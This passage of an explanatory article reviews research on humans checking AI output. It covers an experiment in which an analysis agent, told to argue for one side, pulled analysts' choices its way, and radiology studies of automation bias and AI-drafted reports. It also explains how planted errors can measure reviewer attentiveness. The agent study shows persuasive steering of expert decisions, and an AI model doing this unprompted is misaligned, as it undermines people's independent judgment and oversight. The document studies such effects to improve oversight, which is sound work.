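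KIberblick reports that even without instructions to favour a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use it, their analyses may agree because they share an agent, and that agreement would look like independent confirmation.

The influence would probably be smaller in some other settings, because the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

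### Did it help to take a side first?

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. For the 38 cases in which the analyst had already taken a side, 新智元 reports that the analyst switched in 60% of cases when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points.

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different approach on two of the four choices. The analyst told it to go ahead with its recommendation.

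Taking a side first may still be of some use. The agent had less influence over people who had already done so, though it still had a lot. The figure for these people should be compared with the 72 points by which the agent shifted choices overall, because both measure how much the agent's preference changed the final choice.

Even this modest advantage is uncertain. With only 38 cases, the margin of error on the 53 points is roughly 25 in either direction, a range that includes 72. The researchers also didn't randomly assign analysts to take a side first, so those who did may have known more or cared more about that particular choice. A proper test would require half the analysts, chosen at random, to record a choice and a reason before the agent gave its own. The researchers suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for each option, but they tested neither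 approach.

### What to commit to when the draft is long

A reviewer can answer a yes-or-no question independently in seconds, but doing the same for a 20-page report takes as long as writing it, so the AI draft saves no time. If writing takes 40 minutes and checking takes 15, a reviewer who does both spends 55 minutes. An organisation could instead ask for a full independent answer on only a sample of drafts. The average time would then be 15 minutes plus 40 times the sampled share, so using drafts would save time overall as long as the sample was under about 62% of them. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose reserving the most demanding designs for the small fraction of cases where software predicts that they would improve the decision.

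The independent answer may also be worse than the draft. Besides the 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial, 11 others chose to work without the agent. Six of the 11 made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50. The 11 also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. Because they chose to work without the agent, they may have differed from the others in skill. But it would be a mistake to assume that a reviewer's unaided work is correct and judge the AI's against it.

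Partial commitments should catch different errors depending on what the reviewer writes down before seeing the draft. A verdict, such as whether a patient needs urgent care, would expose a wrong conclusion. A list of expected findings would help with omissions, because the reviewer can look for each item in the draft. An outline of the main choices, such as what to measure and which farms to include, would address the kind of influence seen in Anthropic's trial. None of these would do much to catch a mistyped drug name or a wrong figure in a table, because nobody would think to write those details down in advance.

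There is very little direct evidence on any of them for long drafts. Buçinca's participants gave complete answers, but their task had only two menus. The analyst with the 40-minute plan had made something like an outline and still gave way on two points, but we can't tell from one case how outlines usually work. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers who first list what they expect to find catch more errors in a long AI draft. In radiology, where reports often begin from a short list of findings, researchers have at least compared reading orders.

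Some researchers have moved the check to an earlier stage instead. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) concerns the plan that an AI proposes before it writes. A plan is short enough to judge in full, and correcting it saves the reviewer from reworking a finished text. *AI Watchdog* cites related research in which people were better at checking and steering a data analysis when it was split into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. Reviewers in such a system still see the AI's plan first, though, so it may anchor them just as a draft would. Asking reviewers to list their own steps before they see the AI's would avoid that with little extra work.

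Experts may divide up long work unprompted. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using the same agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise were more likely to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result. With 20 people and no random assignment, the study can't show that dividing the task caused the better work. But it suggests that a practical way to use judgment-first review on long drafts is to ask for the reviewer's view before each major part, when the reviewer can still form one in a minute or two.

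## What has radiology found about when to show the AI's reading?

Radiology departments already have to choose when to show the AI's reading, because approved AI products fit into the work at different points. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three arrangements. With the AI as second reader, the radiologist interprets the images alone and then reviews them again with the AI's results. Many approved products work this way. With the AI as concurrent reader, its results are on the screen throughout. With the AI as first reader, the software marks possible findings for the radiologist to examine. Software can also show its results only on request, and newer systems write a draft report that the radiologist edits and signs.

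Two experiments compared the first two orders. In one, radiologists who read the images first followed less of the AI's advice, good or bad. In the other, the order made hardly any difference.

### Before or after the radiologist's own reading

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates next to the X-ray from the start. The others gave a provisional answer for every finding before they saw the estimates, and could then revise their answers.

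Those who answered before seeing the AI's reading agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their answer and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. Surprisingly, they took no longer than the others.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw it early should have benefited from agreeing with it more. They did only marginally better, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Some arithmetic shows why the gain had to be small. For a yes-or-no finding, the order matters only where the radiologist's own answer would differ from the AI's. Suppose that seeing the AI first makes radiologists side with it in an extra share x of those disagreements, regardless of who is right. Their accuracy then changes by

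x × (AI's accuracy − radiologist's accuracy)

If the AI is right 94% of the time, the radiologist 90%, and x is 20%, the gain is 0.8 percentage points. If the AI is less accurate than the radiologist, showing its reading first would do harm. So the best order depends on which is more accurate, and that may differ from one finding to the next. Fogliato and colleagues found that showing the AI's reading early had very little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal.

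The veterinary results should be read with some caution, because the researchers deliberately favoured X-rays on which experts disagreed. They counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, so some of the AI's readings that were counted as mistakes were matters of opinion.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the second comparison, which Pesapane and colleagues published in European Radiology in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and heatmaps of the areas that led to them. At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

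When an altered AI rating appeared before the radiologist's decision, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, the radiologist abandoned a correct first rating for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). With so few cases, the true difference could be about 10 percentage points larger or smaller than the two points observed. The first count also includes some cases that the radiologist would have rated wrongly without any AI, while the second includes only cases that the radiologist had first rated correctly. Rating the case before seeing the AI's rating may therefore have given no protection.

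This makes the later advice to read the scan before seeing the AI's reading look premature. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls reading first "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer", but the experiment gives little sign that it protects. A better argument for reading first is that radiologists who record their own reading before seeing the AI's can easily log every disagreement, which Pesapane also recommends so that a department learns where its software fails.

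The heatmaps seemed to help much more, cutting both rates to about 17–18%. But the session with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had the most practice. The alterations may also have been easier to spot in that session. If the maps still came from the AI's original analysis, a rating that the researchers had raised would have appeared beside a map showing little cause for concern. If the AI made a real mistake, its map would usually agree with the wrong rating, and Pesapane warns that such maps can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

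Reviewers sometimes have good reason to change their minds after seeing the AI's reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their first readings. When they changed a rating, the reasons were divided fairly evenly between seeing something they had overlooked until the AI pointed it out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A tool that asked reviewers why they revised a reading could distinguish changes based on a second look at the image from changes based on deference to the AI.

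Less evidence is available on showing the AI's reading only when the radiologist requests it. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that a Dutch team was running studies to compare this approach with showing the reading as soon as a case opens.

### Does the AI save time?

Whether AI speeds up reading depends on the task and the software as well as the order. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans and had to examine the AI's marks before the original images. Their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, both radiologists were slower with AI.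 The junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds, and the senior's rose from 89 to 103.

Many of the faster readers in Munich assumed that the software would catch nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about any it might miss. This may have been risky, but the experiment could not measure the risk because the researchers had chosen cases for the AI's correct finds and false alarms, and none for its misses.

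The AI both helped and hurt the three least experienced readers the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. But where the AI had raised a false alarm, they rated the spot as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only seven with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating 19 times whether or not they had the AI.

### What wrong AI output does

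The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
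|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Nobody rated these mammograms without suggestions, so the gaps combine any help from right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones. For example, a radiologist who scored 50% unaided would show the same drop from 80% to 20% if right suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones took 30 away. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard. Experience did help. On the researchers' measure of bias, overly pessimistic suggestions pulled the least experienced group more than three times as far as the most experienced.

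*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers (about ten) on their own and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

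The readers also made fewer fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers detected nearly half as many cancers. Some readers probably looked at the lesion and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

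A narrower search is also part of how AI helps when it is right. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With a mostly accurate AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1% without it, and they looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4. The chance that they rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case, a measure of overall accuracy, rose from 93% to 97%. Reading time did not change significantly, so the extra attention to marked areas had to come from the rest of the image, where any cancers the AI missed would be.

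Oddly, Taib's readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the AI. Low scores may have reassured them, since each mark had a score out of 100 and the software showed any mark scoring at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, none scoring above 35. When reading alone, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in this case, but only two did with the AI.

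Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call anything cancer by the second round. That would raise the number of healthy women they cleared and lower the number of unmarked cancers they found, even if the AI had no influence on individual cases. Everyone worked without the AI first, so the order of the rounds can't rule this out.

### Keeping the AI's result on file

How radiologists respond to wrong AI output may depend on who will see it later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists decide whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. Half showed lung cancer. The radiologists read the set four times, at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with AI results the researchers had made up. These results were wrong for 12 patients, calling four cancers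 normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. In two of the AI sessions, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other they believed it would be deleted. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal.

| Session | Missed the 4 cancers that the AI called normal | Ordered a scan for the 8 healthy chests that the AI called abnormal |
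|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly did harm, but the benefits of deleting the result and of showing boxes are much less certain. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, leaving five, so each figure in the middle column comes from 20 readings and each in the right-hand column from 40. Deleting the result prevented about two unnecessary scans in 40 readings, but its effect on missed cancers could be due to chance. Showing boxes prevented two or three missed cancers in 20 readings, although none of those X-rays had a box, because the AI had called them normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort that the radiologists could put into the unmarked ones. The improvement could also have come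 from practice, since the session with boxes was always last.

Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel legally safer agreeing with an AI result that is on file. Two of the radiologists in Munich similarly said they would feel obliged to follow up an aneurysm the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it was there. This pressure could be stronger in a hospital than in an experiment where nobody could be sued. However, deleting the AI's results would destroy the record of disagreements that a department needs to find its software's weak points.

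### Editing an AI-written report

A draft report commits the radiologist to more than a mark does, because it already describes the whole image. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested draft reports with three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, using 20 chest CT scans. For some scans, the readers edited the usual template, which describes a normal chest. For others, they edited a simulated AI draft that GPT-4 had written from the patient's original report. Half of these drafts contained one to three planted errors.

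Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began as drafts (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 in those that began as templates (about 11 in 29), a difference that could be due to chance. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, 15 to 45 in total. The readers must have fixed many of these, unless most were too minor to count as clinically significant.

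That is encouraging compared with Biro's study, in which doctors let through two thirds of the faulty replies. But a radiologist can check the draft against the scan, whereas a doctor answering a message may have little to check it against. The radiology drafts were also unusually good apart from the planted errors, because they were based on reports by radiologists. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

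Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, separated the effect of an AI draft from that of the form it fills in. Eight trainees and medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays, first by writing free text, then by filling in a form listing the possible findings, and finally by correcting a form that an AI had already filled in. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

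| Result | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray, novices | 28 s | 17 s | 9 s |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray, others | 8 s | 6 s | 7 s |

The form accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved between the first and last columns, so comparing AI drafts with free text would have overstated how much time the AI saved. The form also led people to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart, which the form did not cover. An AI draft with a fixed list of headings could have the same effect.

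The AI raised accuracy, and novices caught up with their more experienced colleagues. The novices also spent about half as long looking at the X-ray as they did when they started from an empty form, though there were only four of them, so the drop could be due to chance. If they were relying on the AI instead of examining the X-ray themselves, they would struggle to catch its mistakes, but the researchers did not report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong.

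The largest body of evidence comes from live use at Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports that began as AI drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists wrote before they had the tool. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds with the tool and did not change among radiologists without it. The radiologists' colleagues rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

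For the median chest X-ray, these radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft, and for other X-rays about 63, so they were clearly not approving drafts unread. Some of those edits may have been stylistic, although the model received each radiologist's name with the images and could presumably imitate their usual wording.

The checks on quality were weaker than the number of reports suggests. A comparison of two sets of 400 reports could easily have missed a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add to finished reports, and found 16 before the tool was introduced and 17 with it. But an error leads to an addendum only if someone notices it. Radiologists could also choose when to use a draft, and they may have done so more often for easier X-rays.

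AI drafts don't always save work. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none at low risk of bias. In one study, radiologists edited AI drafts of the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. They took 18.3 seconds and changed 12.3 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the human baseline. Because the impression is short, a draft saves little typing, and checking it still takes thought.

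### Does rising acceptance mean less checking?

Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. Over the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists were growing more confident in the drafts.

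This could be good or bad. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain a real error. At first a radiologist changes 45 drafts, including 18 of the faulty ones. Later the same radiologist changes only 40, which could happen in two quite different ways:

| Stage | Faulty drafts changed | Sound drafts changed | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 18 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 55% |
| Later, after learning | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 60% |
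| Later, with less checking | 13 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 60% |

A radiologist can save time without losing accuracy by learning which odd wordings are harmless. But one who has stopped checking closely also saves time, and now signs seven faulty reports instead of two. Acceptance and speed look the same in both cases, so only the hit rate and false-alarm rate can distinguish them.

Radiologists certainly had room to learn. In a chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni review, radiologists found only 73.3% of reports by other radiologists acceptable, compared with 70.5% of AI reports, so they evidently object to many things besides clear errors. The five radiologists' ratings of quality and agreement were steady for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones, where a careless approval matters most. The researchers caution that greater comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect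 the accuracy of the final reports. Settling whether radiologists learned would require measuring how many known errors the same radiologists catch in their first hundred drafts and in their last hundred.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Radiologists may give the AI's reading too little weight as often as they give it too much. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring discusses an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They moved towards the AI's assessments, but not far enough, which Moehring calls AI neglect.

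They also treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70% after seeing the image. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%

If the radiologist and the AI are both responding to the same shadow, the probability is still 70%. A radiologist who counts the two readings as separate evidence becomes too sure of a shared impression. In the experiment, the AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident, particularly that a patient was healthy, and less accurate when it was uncertain. This suggests that software should withhold its uncertain readings, and doing so may matter more than whether it shows the confident ones early or late.

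Khoobi's trainees also did worse than their AI. The AI's forms agreed with the experts at 0.81, compared with 0.71 after the trainees corrected them, so on balance the corrections made the forms worse. The researchers had introduced the AI as a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight trainees said they had little trust in it. Such a warning is often sensible, but here it may have reduced accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a similar result from outside imaging, a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

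The same person can both neglect the AI and over-rely on it, because both come from not knowing when the AI is right. Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer makes neglect more likely, as it did for the veterinary radiologists, who stuck to their own answers even though the AI's were better.

### From test sets to clinics

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. The AI suggestions in Dratsch's and Pesapane's studies were wrong 30% of the time. Taib's study used a real AI product, but on cases picked so that it missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The studies needed enough errors to measure how radiologists responded to them, and that response can be informative even when the total harm is not.

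The total depends on how often the AI misses. In Taib's experiment, its presence cost readers 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers it missed. If it misses a share m of all cancers, it must raise detection of the others by

0.32 × m / (1 − m)

just to break even. In the test set, where m was 35%, that is 17 points. With an AI that misses 10%, it is under 4.

A large trial suggests that AI can improve breast cancer screening. Sánchez reports on MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that radiologists weren't missing more. The trial tested a whole way of organising screening, so its results can't show whether radiologists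 should see the AI's marks before or after their own reading.

Each AI error could still do more harm in a clinic than in an experiment. Radiologists who meet few errors have less reason to look for them, much as people miss more targets when targets are rare. Simulated tools also leave out the months of good results that lead people to trust a real one. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that someone used to an AI that performs well might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representing its own patients.

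## Can planted errors show whether reviewers are reading, and keep them reading?

Unlike the approval rate, planted errors can show whether radiologists are still checking drafts closely, because the department knows where the errors are.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted targets for years. In their data, planted targets can measure attention fairly well once each screener has been shown about a hundred. It is less clear whether they also make people more attentive. Most of the evidence on this comes from people searching pictures, who improved mainly at finding the kinds of target the researchers had planted.

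### How to plant an error

At airports, software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the procedure in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the image again without the added item. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. Airports typically add items to the images of 1–4% of bags.

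There is no standard version for AI drafts, but the same steps could be adapted:

1. Collect errors that the AI has really made, and sort them by type and seriousness.
2. Tell reviewers that some drafts will contain plants, without saying which.
3. Pick drafts at random, at a fixed rate such as 3 in 100. Put one error in each, and keep a clean copy.
4. Record whether the reviewer corrects the error, flags it or approves it.
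5. Reveal the plant as soon as the reviewer has decided, whether or not they caught it.
6. Restore the original wording and have the reviewer check that passage again before anyone uses the draft.

The easiest errors to collect for planting are those that reviewers have already corrected, but somebody noticed every one of them. To include the kinds that people overlook, an expert has to check a sample of approved drafts for errors the reviewers missed. A planted error can also be a deletion, such as removing the advice to seek urgent care from a reply to a patient, which tests whether reviewers notice omissions.

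Every planted error must be definitely wrong, or the software will record a miss when a reviewer reasonably leaves it unchanged. It should also be consistent with the rest of the draft. If someone changes a dose in one sentence but leaves the correct dose in the next, a reviewer can catch the error by noticing the contradiction, without knowing anything about the drug.

Planted errors are harder to remove from text than from an airport X-ray, where the planted gun is only an image on the screen. A reviewer who misses a planted dose may change later sentences to match it, so restoring the original number may not repair the draft. A clinic also can't rely on reviewers to remove the planted errors. If it plants an error in each of 30 of its 1,000 weekly drafts and doctors miss 30% of them, nine false statements a week would reach patients. The software therefore has to block every draft containing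 a planted error until it has restored the original wording and the reviewer has approved the result.

Another option is to plant an entirely invented draft. Where screeners can't see the luggage, some airports show them a complete stored image of a bag with a threat in it. Staff can check these images in advance and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. An invented draft would be safer than an altered one because the software could delete it afterwards. But a family doctor might notice that they had never met the patient, and a programmer might notice that the code being changed didn't exist.

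### What the catches show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, a hit rate of 70%. With so few planted errors, luck matters a lot, and the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer caught 70 of 100, the interval would be about 60% to 78%.

Plants can also give an estimate of how many real errors are left. Suppose the same reviewer caught 7 real errors along with the 14 plants. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 7 are about 70% of the total:

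real errors = 7 × 20/14 = 10

So about three real errors remain. The interval for the hit rate gives a range of one to eight, and the true uncertainty is wider because luck also affected how many real errors the reviewer caught. The formula is useless if the reviewer finds no real errors, because its estimate is then zero no matter how many planted errors the reviewer missed.

This method comes from software testing, where it is called error seeding or fault seeding. It is usually credited to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 IBM report on the statistical validation of computer programs. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes the basic version, in which someone adds faults to a program without telling the testers, and the share they find indicates how effective the testing is. Cameron notes that this works only if the seeded faults are representative of the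 real ones.

A reviewer may find some kinds of error much more easily than others, which can throw the estimate off badly. Suppose half the plants are typing mistakes, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and half are missing warnings, of which the reviewer catches 40%. The overall hit rate is 65%, so 7 real errors caught would suggest about 11 in total, with four remaining. But if four fifths of the real errors are missing warnings, the hit rate on real errors is

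0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

In that case, there were about 14 real errors, and seven remain. An organisation should therefore report a separate hit rate for each type of error, and combine the rates only if it has some idea of how common each type is.

Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. A reviewer who misses a share m of errors will catch all of n plants with probability

(1 − m)ⁿ

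A reviewer who misses 5% of planted errors still has a 36% chance of catching all 20. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes a perfect score on at least 59 planted errors, because only then does that reviewer's chance of catching them all fall below 5%.

A doctor who reviews 100 drafts a week, 3% of which contain a planted error, would need about 20 weeks to see 60 planted errors. Thirty such doctors in a clinic would together see 90 in a week. The clinic could therefore learn how well its review process works as a whole long before it could fairly judge any one doctor.

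### What airports have learned

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is usually considered enough for comparing groups or for a first indication, but it should be at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals.

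A standard formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long should have a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. The formula predicts that 159 would give 0.8 and about 360 would give 0.9. By the last half-year, it took 189 to reach 0.7. The screeners were catching more of the threats by then, and most scores were so near the maximum that they barely distinguished one screener from another. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

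These numbers matter because the European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Suppose a clinic retrained every doctor who caught 14 or fewer of 20 planted errors. About one in 15 doctors with a true hit rate of 85% would be retrained because of bad luck alone.

The airport regularly sent people through security with prohibited items, so it could also check whether the scores predicted how well screeners found real threats. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, and those with better scores on projected threats found more. For an average screener, a score one standard deviation higher went with an increase from 79% to roughly 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that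 someone would find 90% of real bombs.

One reason for the gap could be that projected threats look fake. Some screeners say they recognise them, for instance when a bomb sits at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this helps screeners. In the study, 83 screeners inspected images from a sample of 600, with and without the projected threats, which other screeners had rated for realism. About one threat in six was noticeably out of line with its surroundings, which made it easier to find. But the researchers estimated that without such cases the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

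The choice of bag mattered much more. When the researchers left out threats projected onto uncluttered images, the hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Planting errors only in short, simple drafts would probably make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest projecting more threats into fairly complicated bags, which would make them harder to find and more realistic. A clinic could likewise plant more of its errors in long replies to patients with several problems, as long as it still planted some in simple replies.

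Like many tests of this kind, the airport data lack a false-alarm rate. The software counted how often screeners rejected bags with no projected threat, but many of those bags broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. Reviewers of AI drafts also change correct passages for good reasons, including style. To calculate d′, someone would have to check a sample of the edits and decide which were meant to fix errors that weren't there.

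### Do plants keep people alert?

Planted errors might counteract the prevalence effect by making errors less rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection of rare targets. That remedy was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

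*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how the bursts worked. Participants searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, with targets in half of the images, and gave feedback during the bursts. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms because they had become more suspicious. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects, measured by d′, stayed about the same.

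Later experiments with professionals were more encouraging. Bursts improved d′ among people who screen cell samples for cervical cancer and among airport screeners. Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the airport screeners searched several sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. They did better in that set and in the next one, when threats were rare again, though some of the later improvement may have come from practice. The effect of a burst also seems to wear off within a few dozen trials, so a doctor who did one before work might lose the benefit well before midday.

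Scattering the planted errors through the work might avoid this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials without feedback. In one part of the experiment, half the students also had 50 planted Ts scattered among these trials, and a red circle marked each planted T after they responded. The other half had their planted Ts in a single burst. Both methods helped students find more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

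*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared scattered plants with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. Students searched for simulated tumours, either in pairs or alone with a large number of plants. The researchers explained the purpose of the plants because they thought professional radiologists would be impossible to deceive. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were higher with plants, and d′ was about the same as with two readers. The researchers had hoped to move on to a clinical trial, but because of these results they decided not to recommend one.

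The experiments used very different numbers of plants. In the table, the plants and extra trials are per 100 ordinary ones.

| Experiment | Ordinary trials with a target | Added trials per 100 | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's bursts (2007) | 2% | 40, half with targets | Rose | Rose |
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment | 10% | 20 plants | Rose | No clear change |
| Becker and colleagues, fourth experiment | 20% | 33 plants | Rose from 69% to 74% | No clear change |
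| *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* | 4% | About 71 plants | Rose | Rose |

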